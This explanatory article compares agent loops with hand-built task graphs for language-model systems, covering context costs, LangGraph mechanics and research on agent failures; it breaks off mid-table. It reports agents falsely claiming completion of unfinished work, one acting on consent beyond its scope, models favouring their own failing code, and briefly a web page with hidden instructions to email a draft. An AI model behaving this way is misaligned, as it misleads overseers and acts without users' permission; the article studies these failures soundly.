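# Hand-built task graphs and open-ended agent loops in language-model systems

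## Who decides the next step: calls, agent loops and task graphs

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. Developers build programs that use it for jobs with many steps, such as fixing a bug or handling a refund request. The developer can set the order beforehand, as a graph of steps and permitted moves, and call the model only inside the steps. Alternatively, the program can call the model after every step to choose the next one, and continue until the model stops. Both designs are common, and many systems nest one inside the other.

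The running example is the task of writing a cited report on an open research question, such as why insects in a region have declined. At the start, nobody knows which sources exist, how much they agree, or how many searches it will take to find out.

### Model calls, tools and context

The basic unit is the model call. A program sends the model some text, called the prompt, and the model returns some text, which ends the call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened its interface to developers in 2023. The company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the original principle as "tokens in, tokens out", where tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. The interface has grown since then, but one request still gets one turn from the model.

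Whatever text the model can see when it makes a decision is its context. A compact formal version comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early paper on models that act as well as write. By step $t$ the system has received observations $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ and taken actions $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$. Its context is the whole sequence so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

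The language model chooses the next action. It acts as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action $a_t$ based on the context $c_t$. Here the context is a growing transcript. If the program drops an earlier search result from the transcript, the model chooses its next action without that result.

A tool is an operation that the model can request and other code performs, such as a web search, a database query or a change to a file. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The program sends the model the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with a structured request, such as the name of the search tool and a phrase to look up. The program runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The harness is all the code around the model that gives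 it tools, context and limits. Since requests for a developer's own tools pass through that code, the developer can log, count or refuse them.

Control flow is the set of rules that decide which step of a program runs next. In ordinary software a programmer writes these rules, such as showing an error page if a payment fails. In a program that uses a language model, the model can make some of these decisions instead. Kovalenko (2026), in *AI Agent or Deterministic Workflow*, treats "who decides what the next step will be" as the question that settles the architecture, and builds a small system for sorting support tickets in four ways. The first uses keyword rules and no model. The second makes a single model call, gets a structured answer and leaves the decision to code. The third gives the model tools and lets it choose what to look up, and the fourth has a dispatcher that passes tickets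 to two specialists. All four give the same answer in a demonstration, but they differ in running cost, response time, how a bad model release affects them and how hard it is to explain a decision afterwards. Kovalenko's sample runs by default on a scripted stand-in for a model, so it shows how many calls each design makes and what each part is allowed to do, but not how accurate the designs are.

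### Workflows, agents and the scale between them

Developers now usually cite the distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang drew in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). They define workflows as systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They call both "agentic systems".

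A workflow is a running task graph, which is a set of steps and the permitted moves between them. Each step is a node, which can hold a model call, a tool call, ordinary code, a human approval or a whole agent. Each permitted move is an edge, sometimes with a condition. The graph is hand-built when a developer fixed the nodes and edges before the run. In an agent loop, the model picks an action, receives the result, and decides what to do next and when to stop, with no graph of the task to follow.

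A program can produce the cited report at any of four points on the scale between the two. With one call, the program asks the model for a report and prints the reply. In a fixed chain, the steps run in the same order for every question: one call writes search queries, code runs them, another call drafts the report from the results, and a third compares the citations with the sources. The chain may include a gate, which is a check that a result must pass before the run continues, such as a rule that every paragraph needs a source.

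A task graph can let the model choose part of the route. At a router, a node with several outgoing edges, the model picks which edge to follow. It might send a medical question to a database of clinical trials and a historical one to an archive, but it can choose only among branches that the developer wrote. In an agent loop, the model can take any available action at any turn. It might search twice or forty times, or start a draft early, throw it away and search again. The developer still limits the available actions by supplying the list of tools, and Schluntz and Zhang note that developers commonly add stopping conditions such as a maximum number of turns.

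The model's control over the order and number of steps increases along this scale, but its freedom over what it writes within a step doesn't have to. Even in a rigid chain, a model at a drafting step can write in favor of any conclusion that its sources support.

Schluntz and Zhang call the line between workflows and agents an "important architectural distinction", but other writers see no sharp line. Pocock, in *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, reads it as a gradient of autonomy. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an essay on the Hugging Face site, also argues for a spectrum, and proposes asking who controls the next action while the program is running. By this test, several model "roles" that debate, retry and vote still form a workflow if a developer could list every branch and stopping condition in advance. A program that draws up a graph and then rewrites it based on results is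 an agent, even if its output looks like a flowchart.

The test gives a less clear answer for a model-written graph, which the model composes for one task and ordinary code then executes, as in the Claude Code feature that Vonk (2026) describes in *Dynamic workflows*. *Workflow vs. Agent* counts it as a workflow as long as nothing revises the plan during the run. Anthropic's own classification also has a borderline case, a pattern it files under workflows in which a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand. The developer has fixed the sequence of dividing, delegating and combining, but the model decides how many subtasks there are and what each contains.

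### The quarrel over the word "agent"

The word "agent" was hard to define long before language models. In 1994 Michael Wooldridge reported a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers much as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. The standard textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is wide enough to include a thermostat. As Andrew quotes it in *What is an agent?*, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors.

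Simon Willison, a programmer who has collected definitions of "agent" for years, welcomed the Anthropic post because it gave a definition and kept to it. In his own post, *Building effective agents*, he complained that most people who use the word assume that everyone shares their meaning. He had asked for definitions on Twitter and received 211, which a model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025 he thought that engineers had converged on a definition. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) adopted the formula that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where the goal implies that the loop ends.

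His main exception was OpenAI, which has used several definitions. The company's practical guide to building agents is fairly close to Anthropic's definition, excluding applications that contain a model but do not use it to control the workflow's execution. *Building agents*, OpenAI's course for beginners, defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools for acting on the user's behalf. Willison also collected a definition from press material for the company's 2025 developer conference, which describes an agent only as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user".

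Which systems a claim about agents covers depends on the definition used. The fixed chain for the cited report searches the web for its user under instructions, so it is an agent by OpenAI's beginners' definition but a workflow by Anthropic's. A survey that finds "agents" in most large companies may therefore have counted many fixed pipelines. "Agent loop" is a safer term because it refers to the control flow, not the product category.

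### From prompt chains to the 2024 distinction

*AI Chains* (2021), by Tongshuang Wu, Michael Terry and Carrie Cai, split a task into several model calls and fed the output of one into the next. A year later, *ReAct*, by Yao and colleagues, let the model choose each step. It prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions, and gave it three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. On FEVER, a test of checking factual claims, the loop was right 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. The best results came from combining the loop with reasoning without tools, using a fixed rule to switch between them. If the loop had no answer to a HotpotQA question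 after seven steps, the program sampled 21 lines of reasoning without tools and took the majority answer. This scored 35.1%, against 33.4% for the majority vote alone. The paper that made the loop popular therefore already included a fixed branch around it. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed why the prompts helped. It traced performance on tasks such as the household text game ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and found no benefit from interleaving reasoning with action. That objection applies more to the prompting style than to the control flow, which stayed in use longer.

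In spring 2023, two open-source programs made agent loops widely known. AutoGPT took a goal from the user and let GPT-4 choose actions toward it, including web searches. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks written entirely by the model, but worked through it in a hand-built cycle: do the top task, propose new ones, reorder the list. Libraries for the more prescriptive style developed over the same period. LangChain, first released in October 2022, packaged chains of calls. In early 2024 its makers released LangGraph, in which developers declare nodes and edges and may include cycles. By the time Schluntz and Zhang wrote, developers had many frameworks but no settled vocabulary. They reported that the most successful teams they had worked with used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks, and they advised starting with direct calls to the model.

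Part of that advice is out of date. *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's post now opens with a note that much of the "tooling landscape" it describes has changed since December 2024, and dates the page's last modification to October 9, 2026. The note refers readers to an account of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the harness for the customer. In that account, Anthropic expects harnesses to keep changing and tries to keep only the interfaces stable. Ganglani thinks the note is about tools and doesn't affect the distinction between workflows and agents, and its wording supports him. A burst of videos in late November 2026 still claimed that Anthropic had given up on agents. In *Anthropic Moving Away From AI Agents?*, Ganglani (2026) traced that claim to a talk by Zhang and a colleague, Mahesh Murag. He says they argued against using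 one general-purpose agent for everything and for packaged instructions that a model loads when a task needs them, with checks that run outside the model.

### Why fix the steps of an open-ended problem?

The standard advice is to match the design to the task. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the simplest design that works, often a single call with some retrieved documents and examples. When a task needs more, they recommend workflows for "well-defined tasks" and agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or "hardcode a fixed path". The cited report should go to an agent loop under that advice.

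Yet developers routinely build graphs for this sort of work, and the same post gives examples. Its workflow section includes searches that gather and analyze information from many sources. It also includes searches that run for several rounds, with an evaluating model deciding whether to search again, so the number of rounds can't be known beforehand.

One explanation is that developers over-build. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis describes a design that companies often propose: a classifier of the user's intent, a fixed reasoning pipeline and separate branches for recommendations, all under a coordinator of several agents. Reviewers usually replied that the model could now manage without most of these parts. A clear prompt, four or five simple tools and firm checks on the output would have covered most cases. Sometimes the architecture had copied the company's org chart.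 The account is hardly neutral, since Anthropic sells the models and the hosted loop, and these companies are its customers. It is still a serious rival explanation, and if it is right, many graphs are left over from weaker models.

The other explanation, and the one to test, is that a task's stages can be fixed while its content stays open. The report on insects needs a question, sources, a reading of those sources, a draft and a check of each citation, whatever the findings turn out to be. A developer can put those stages in order without knowing the findings, and an edge from reading back to searching lets the number of searches vary. "Open-ended" can mean uncertainty about what a step will produce or about which steps the job needs. A hand-built graph can handle a lot of the first kind but has trouble with the second.

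Suppose the reading shows that the insects never declined and that the counting method changed. The sensible next step is to rewrite the question, but a graph with no edge from reading back to framing can't do that. The developer can add that edge, but only after thinking of this possibility. A capable model in a loop might go through the graph's stages without being told to, and the graph would then sacrifice flexibility for very little benefit. How often either case occurs depends on the model as much as on the task, so a useful comparison runs both designs on the same model.

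## How an agent loop runs, what it costs and how it fails

An agent loop is a short program. In outline it looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
for turn in 1 .. limit:
    reply = model(context)               # read context, choose action
    if reply has no tool request:        # test for stopping
        return reply
    result = execute(reply.request)      # run the tool
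    context = context + reply + result   # append the result
return "turn limit reached"
```

The model usually ends the run just by sending a reply with no tool request in it.

Working systems add a good deal of code around these lines. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Before each model call, OpenDev collects any messages the user has typed since the last turn and trims the context if it is getting full. It can also make an extra call in which the model reasons without tools, because Bui found that models with tools available tend to act too soon. A run ends when the model replies without a tool request, calls a special completion tool, uses up its three reminders after an error, or reaches the turn limit. If the model tries to stop while its to-do list still has open items, the program first reminds it of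 them. An agent loop therefore also has some fixed control flow, but none of it is specific to the task.

### Seven turns on the insect question

In this invented run on the report about insect decline, the model has tools for searching, opening documents and running calculations.

| Turn | Action the model chooses | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for studies of insect numbers in the region | Three papers, all using data from one network of traps |
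| 2 | Open the newest paper | Catches fell 60%, with most of the fall in 2009 |
| 3 | Search for changes in weather and pesticide use around 2009 | Nothing unusual |
| 4 | Open the trap network's field manual | The network switched to smaller traps in spring 2009 |
| 5 | Search for sites that ran both kinds of trap side by side | A technical report with two years of paired counts |
| 6 | Rescale the later counts using the paired data | The fall shrinks from 60% to 15% |
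| 7 | Write the report, with no tool request | The run ends |

The user asked why the insects had declined, but at turn 4 most of the recorded decline turns out to come from the equipment. The model then looks for paired counts, and the final report addresses how much of the decline was real instead of why it happened.

The program never mentions traps, but the search at turn 5 was possible because the model chooses each action from the whole context, which by then included the manual. The loop needs only a search tool and a model that can identify the manual's relevance, with no edge from reading back to framing. A weaker model could have read the same page at turn 4 and still written about pesticides.

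### What the growing context costs

A model call keeps nothing from the call before it, so the program sends the whole context again on every turn. Let the starting context be $b$ tokens long, and let each turn add $m$ tokens of requests and results. On turn $k$ the model reads $b + (k-1)m$ tokens, and over $n$ turns it reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(b+(k-1)m\bigr) = nb + \frac{mn(n-1)}{2}$$

With $b = 2{,}000$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $n = 50$, the total is 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so in a run of 100 turns the model reads 5,150,000 tokens, almost four times as many.

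In a graph with fifty nodes, where each node reads 2,000 tokens of its own instructions and a 1,500-token handoff from earlier nodes, the total is 50 × 3,500 = 175,000 tokens, less than a seventh of what the loop reads. The comparison somewhat favors the graph, because it assumes that somebody knew which 1,500 tokens the next node would need, whereas the model in the loop has 51,000 tokens in its context by turn 50. In the insect example, a short handoff after turn 2 might well have kept the 60% figure but dropped the name of the trap network, and without that name nothing would have led to the manual.

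Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits agent loops because each context is the previous one with text added at the end. Of the 1,325,000 tokens in the example, the model reads only 51,000 for the first time. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them costs nothing extra, the whole run costs as much as 178,400 full-price tokens, about the same as the fifty nodes without caching. The quadratic term remains, with a smaller coefficient, and the model still has to work from the same long text.

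Context compaction shortens the text itself. As Bui describes it, OpenDev starts replacing old tool results with brief references when the context reaches 80% of the model's maximum. It prunes old outputs at 85% and has a model summarize the conversation at 99%. If compaction keeps the context below $C$ tokens, the model reads at most $nC$ tokens over $n$ turns, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. However, rewriting earlier text breaks the match that caching relies on, and the model can no longer see whatever the summary leaves out.

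### Mistakes that stay in the context

The context also keeps the model's own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether old errors cause new ones. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

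With no errors in their history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of planted errors rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after many errors the likely continuation is another error. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns also helped, but that works for a running total because the older turns no longer matter, and an agent writing a report with citations can't discard its early reading as easily.

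The Qwen3 result is encouraging because many current agents use reasoning models, but it comes from one family of models doing arithmetic. The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker because it relies on manual judgments about failures that could have had several causes. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's notes on failed agent runs for cases where the agent repeated or built on its own mistakes. They put the share at roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld.

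*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by models including ones from the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families. In software tasks, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This fits self-conditioning but doesn't establish it, because hard tasks produce clusters of wrong steps whether or not the model is influenced by its earlier ones, and a bad command can leave files in a worse state for later steps.

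The same runs suggest that the quality of feedback matters a great deal. In the software runs, the agent's reasoning overlooked its first mistake in 76% of cases, yet agents still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what the reasoning had missed. Agents at the terminal usually acknowledged the mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to poorer feedback at the terminal. A loop that writes a research report is closer to the terminal runs, since no error message appears when a paragraph misrepresents a paper.

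### Stopping early

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (June 2026) names three failures that become more likely as Claude works longer in one context: stopping early, drifting from the goal, and preferring its own results. In its example of stopping early, the model deals with 35 of 50 items in a security review and declares the job done. The post promotes dynamic workflows, the company's feature for model-written graphs, as a remedy. It gives no failure rates, but other researchers have measured all three failures.

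The pseudo-code shows why agents stop early. The loop ends when the model doesn't ask for another tool, and nothing compares the state of the work with the task. For *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) built 47 simulated cases from real ones in which an advocate helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, with up to 150 actions per run. Of the 1,053 runs that failed to reach every required outcome, 744 ended because the agent closed the case with work still open. Only 219 reached the action limit, so a higher limit would not have helped most of the failed runs.

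The agents' closing reports were a poor guide to whether they had finished the task. Of the 717 reports that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from unfinished runs. Such claims were true 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a route through each case that a program had verified. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could carry out a good plan far more reliably than they could find one. This is some of the best evidence for fixing the steps, but the gain is an upper bound because the verifying program had access to the hidden facts of each case. A developer who builds a graph in advance has to write one route, or a few, for cases that nobody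 has seen yet.

Sometimes a model seems to finish a stage and then wait for a reply, as it would in a conversation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had to complete a research project alone. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had a hypothesis but no experiment, and it stopped with the message "Ready for your next instruction". This ended the project because the loop was unattended.

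*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models can tell how far along they are in a task. In simulated telecom support cases, the model had to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage, and the researchers compared the tag with the actual state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right about 90% of the time or more before acting and nearly as often after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, after the researchers disregarded a formatting problem in Astra's tags. Once the task was complete, they were right only 48% to 64% of the time, and all their wrong tags named an earlier stage. The newest models in the test therefore tended to underreport their progress at the end. An agent that does this wastes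 turns, which is a less serious mistake than abandoning the job.

A harness can also require evidence of completion before it lets the model stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested this by starting agents from unfinished states. A comparison controller ended 40 of 66 runs too early, while one that required evidence ended none too early. But this requirement doesn't give the model a way to complete the task. The stricter controller recorded a successful recovery in only 18 of its 66 runs, and 17 of those went on to finish with evidence.

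### Drifting from the goal

An agent can lose track of what the user asked for as it works, and compaction is one cause. Anthropic notes that every round of summarizing loses detail, including instructions of the form "don't do X". In the insect report, the user might ask at the start for no sources funded by pesticide makers. If a summary at turn 30 records the findings but omits that restriction, the model cannot follow it at turn 31.

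Models also fail to follow instructions that are still in their context. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models and sorted the failures by cause. In one example, a shopping agent instructed to buy only new goods sets the right filter, navigates through many pages and then puts a "renewed" item in the cart. A larger context window would not prevent this error, because the instruction is still in the agent's context when it happens.

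The patient-advocacy runs support the same conclusion. Vasudevan and colleagues offered every agent a guide to obtaining the patient's consent, which stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run once opened. Agents that opened it still acted without a required permission in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that didn't. In one run, Claude Opus 5 obtained consent to contact the patient's primary care office, then cited that consent when it booked an appointment at a different clinic. Among runs that reached every outcome, the first action without a required permission typically came 42% of the way through. Gradual forgetting can't explain most of these lapses, and checking permissions before each action would address them more directly than shortening the run.

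*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models drift from their goal over a long loop. Models ran a simulated investment fund with orders to maximize profit, while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted and the newer models showed essentially no drift. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through a longer run, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

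This design is close to planting errors in a running total, and in both cases the bad history did more damage than the length of the run. Reasoning gave less complete protection here. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully. Some of this was due to how the instructions were worded, as models often invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. GPT-5-mini held to the goal reliably only when the instructions explicitly applied the goal to existing holdings too. For a developer, the riskiest moment may be when one agent hands its full transcript to another.

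### Favoring its own findings

In the insect run, the model that found the paired counts also decided that they answered the question. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had twelve models judge whether code written by themselves and by other models passed particular tests, then compared their verdicts with the real test results. When code had failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. The ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four of the twelve models showed no clear bias.

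*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) sets out an objection to measurements like these, that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Pombal and colleagues largely answer this objection by counting only code that failed. Favoritism may still not be the cause, since the misreading of a problem that led a model to write bad code could also lead it to judge that code correct. Under either explanation, a model in a loop is a weak check on its own work.

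These were judgments of single outputs, but Park and Choi (2026) studied self-assessment inside a loop in a small pilot, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent made a series of changes, and a user simulator that the agent couldn't access scored each one. The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% of them had no effect or made things worse. When the loop accepted changes based on the agent's own assessment, later changes left the result 19% below the best it had reached.

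Adding a separate judge that read all the text didn't fix this, because 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. On a task where the text showed whether the work had succeeded, the judge's false acceptances fell to zero. So the judge's access to evidence mattered more than its independence. In the cited report, a second model can reliably check whether a quotation appears in a source, but it can't tell from the draft alone whether the source counted insects properly.

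### Repeating a failed action

In their study of GPT-5 and Claude 4 runs, Wang and colleagues also describe a web agent that clicks on a page element, gets no response and keeps clicking on it for several steps. Loops do this because the context after a failed click is the same as before plus that click, so the model chooses again from almost the same evidence. If earlier attempts also make further ones more likely, as in self-conditioning, each repetition strengthens the pattern.

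OpenDev automatically checks for repeated tool requests. Bui added the check after seeing agents request the same nonexistent file over and over. The program computes a short fingerprint of each request from the tool's name and inputs, and keeps the last 20. When the same fingerprint appears three times, the program skips the action and adds a warning to the context. If the model then repeats the request, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui includes the pause because a model can ignore a warning but can't continue while execution is paused. The check only catches identical requests, so a model could search for "insect decline causes", then "causes of insect decline", then "why insects decline" without triggering it.

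### Losing track of what depends on what

A transcript records the order in which things happened, but not which conclusions depend on which sources. Suppose the insect report is finished and the technical report with the paired counts turns out to contain an error. The 15% figure and any sentence that relies on it have to change, and the rest should stay the same. In a loop, the model has to find the affected passages by rereading, and it may rewrite correct ones in the process.

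*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) compares loops with a graph on two updates to a policy memo. The graph gives each node's result an identity $k_v = h(\sigma_v, x_v, \{k_u\})$, where $h$ is a hash function, $\sigma_v$ is the node's specification, $x_v$ is its input and the $k_u$ are the identities of the nodes that feed into it. If the identity is unchanged, the program reuses the saved result. Otherwise, it reruns the node and those that depend on it.

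When the researchers changed material unrelated to the memo, the graph left the memo unchanged in every run. This follows almost directly from the design, since a program that reuses a saved file can't alter it. The loops rewrote the memo and often brought in the unrelated material. When the researchers edited an intermediate document, every system got the new constraint into the final memo, but only the graph kept all the intermediate documents consistent with it. The researchers work for ThruWire, a company named on the paper. The loops were competitive on the quality of the final text. Their unneeded rewrites and inconsistent intermediate documents would matter little for a report that someone reads once, but much more for one that a team revises every month.

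## How a hand-built task graph runs

A hand-built task graph makes the dependencies between steps explicit, and ordinary code follows them during the run.

### Nodes, edges and shared state

LangChain's *Graph API*, the documentation for LangGraph, describes a graph as having a state as well as nodes and edges. The state is a set of named slots that hold the run's data, such as the question, the sources and the draft. Each node reads the state, does some work and returns updates to it. A conditional edge calls a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node. That function can be a single line of code, such as a check for an empty list, or it can rely on a model's answer.

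LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called super-steps. All the nodes that are ready run at once, and the framework merges their updates into the state before the next round. This requires a rule for simultaneous writes. Suppose the slot `sources` holds the value $s$ and four parallel searches return the updates $u_1, \ldots, u_4$. The framework combines them with a reducer, a function $r$ that takes the current value and one update:

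$$s' = r(r(r(r(s, u_1), u_2), u_3), u_4)$$

By default, the new value replaces the old one, so $r(s, u) = u$ and only $u_4$ would remain. A developer who forgets to choose a different reducer may lose the other three results without any warning. A reducer that appends each result to a list would keep all four.

### The insect report as a graph

A graph for the cited report could look like this:

```
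STATE
    question, topics, draft, returns = 0    # new value replaces old
    sources, claims, verified               # new items join the list

NODES
    split     topics   = model("divide the question into 3 to 6 topics")
    search    sources  = web_search(model("write a query for this topic"))
    extract   claims   = model("list the claims, each with a quotation")
    verify    verified = claim, if its quotation is in the source and
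                         model("does the quotation support the claim?")
    write     draft    = model("write a cited report from verified claims")
    check     topics   = statements in the draft whose citations fail
    approve   wait for a person to accept or reject the draft

EDGES
    split   -> search     one copy per topic, in parallel
    search  -> extract    one copy per new source, in parallel
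    extract -> verify     one copy per new claim, in parallel
    verify  -> write      once every copy has finished
    write   -> check
    check   -> search     if topics is not empty and returns < 2;
                          add 1 to returns
    check   -> approve    otherwise
    approve -> end
```

The developer has fixed the order of the work, but the model still makes most of the judgments.

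| Node | What the developer fixed | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | Three to six topics, before any search | What the topics are |
| `search` | One query per topic | The wording of the query |
| `extract` | A quotation for every claim | Which statements count as claims |
| `verify` | A search for the exact quotation in the source | Whether the quotation supports the claim |
| `write` | Verified claims only | Structure, emphasis and conclusion |
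| `check` | At most two returns to `search` | Whether each citation supports its sentence |
| `approve` | No publication without a person's consent | Nothing |

`verify` is a gate because only claims that pass it reach the draft. `check` is both a gate and a router. A line of code selects its outgoing edge using a list that depends on the model's verdicts, so the model influences the route indirectly.

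The number of topics is unknown until `split` has run. LangGraph handles this with an instruction called Send, which starts a copy of a node for each item in a list and gives each copy its own input. The run may have to wait for days at `approve`, so LangGraph saves the state in a checkpoint.

In the agent loop's version of this task, the model opened the trap network's manual after reading the newest paper. In the task graph, `split` runs before any reading, so equipment becomes a topic only if the model thinks of it from the question alone. If the model doesn't think of it, a report saying that insects fell by 60% can pass both `verify` and `check`, because the newest paper reports that figure. The person at `approve` may be the first who has a chance to ask about the traps.

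### Graphs that can go back

The edge from `check` to `search` makes this graph a state machine, which moves between a fixed set of stages and may return to earlier ones. It can repeat a stage until the result is good enough, but something has to guarantee that it stops. Without that edge, it would be a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads from a node back to itself. A run through such a graph always ends if every node finishes, because it can't take more super-steps than there are nodes on the longest path.

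In the insect graph, the counter limits the cycle. The five nodes on the cycle run at most three times each, so with `split` and `approve` the run takes at most 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 super-steps. The developer could write out those 17 nodes in a row and drop the backward edge, so a cycle with a limit is shorthand for a longer acyclic graph.

LangChain also gives every run a general limit, but since version 1.1.4 the default has been 10,007 super-steps, enough for 2,001 passes around this cycle. A limit that high prevents an infinite run but not a very expensive one. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which agents in a runaway loop ran up a $47,000 bill, when a run with a proper limit should have cost less than $50. The paper reconstructs the incident as a graph in which an analyzing node and a verifying node pass work back and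 forth with no edge to the end.

### Anthropic's five patterns

Anthropic's December 2024 post describes five patterns for workflows. The insect graph uses four of them and could easily use the fifth.

In **prompt chaining**, each model call works on the output of the previous one, as `extract`, `verify` and `write` do. The developer can add gates between calls. Schluntz and Zhang recommend chaining for tasks that divide cleanly into fixed subtasks. The answer takes longer, but each call's task is easier.

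**Routing** means classifying an input and sending it to the step meant for that kind of input. The developer could add a router after `split` that sends a topic about pesticide sales to government statistics and a topic about insect counts to ecology journals, each with its own prompt. The post also suggests sending easy questions to a cheaper model. Both uses depend on the router classifying inputs accurately.

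**Parallelization** has two forms. In sectioning, independent parts of the work run at once, as the copies of `verify` do. In voting, several calls do the same job and code combines their answers. For example, three calls could judge each quotation, and a claim would pass if two of them accepted it.

**Orchestrator-workers** is the borderline pattern. It looks the same as sectioning on a diagram, but a central model chooses the subtasks. Here the model writes the topics at `split`, so it already controls what the work consists of. It could pick "changes in counting methods", and the graph would search for that without any change to its edges. If the developer had instead listed weather, pesticides and habitat loss as the topics of every report, `search` would be plain sectioning.

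In the **evaluator-optimizer** pattern, one call produces something, another criticizes it, and the cycle repeats. `write` and `check` form such a pair, with further searching in between. Schluntz and Zhang recommend this pattern when the evaluation criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the result. Whether a source supports a sentence is a fairly clear criterion, unlike whether a report is insightful.

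### What a fixed structure makes possible

A node has a defined input and output, so a developer can test it without running the rest of the graph. To test `extract`, for example, a developer could mark the claims in two hundred passages by hand and count how many the node finds. In an agent loop, the same extraction happens partway through a transcript that differs from run to run, which makes it much harder to test in isolation.

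The edges also show which nodes don't depend on each other, so the program can run those nodes at the same time. If each of six searches takes 20 seconds, running them together takes about 20 seconds instead of two minutes. A model in a loop can often request several searches in one turn too, but it has to determine each time that they are independent.

The developer can give each node only the tools it needs. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to email the draft to a stranger. The model at `extract` might try to follow them, but it has no email tool. The instructions could still distort the claims the model extracts, so restricting tools limits what an attack can do but doesn't make the content trustworthy.

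Finally, the developer can trace which inputs produced a result, which matters most when somebody revises finished work. The policy memo in Rosen and Rosen's comparison was about whether a health system should expand remote appointments. Separate nodes covered the evidence on use, payment, operations and cost, followed by nodes for the recommendation criteria and the memo. The graph has to be acyclic because whether the program can reuse a saved result depends on the results before it.

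In one test, the researchers changed material about recruiting clinicians, which had no path to the memo in the graph. In the other, they edited the criteria to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year. GPT-5.2 handled each update three times under each of three conditions. In the first, a "loop" received an ordinary request for an update; in the second, a loop also received a description of the edit; and in the third, the graph received the edit and the dependencies.

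| | Loop | Loop told of the edit | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
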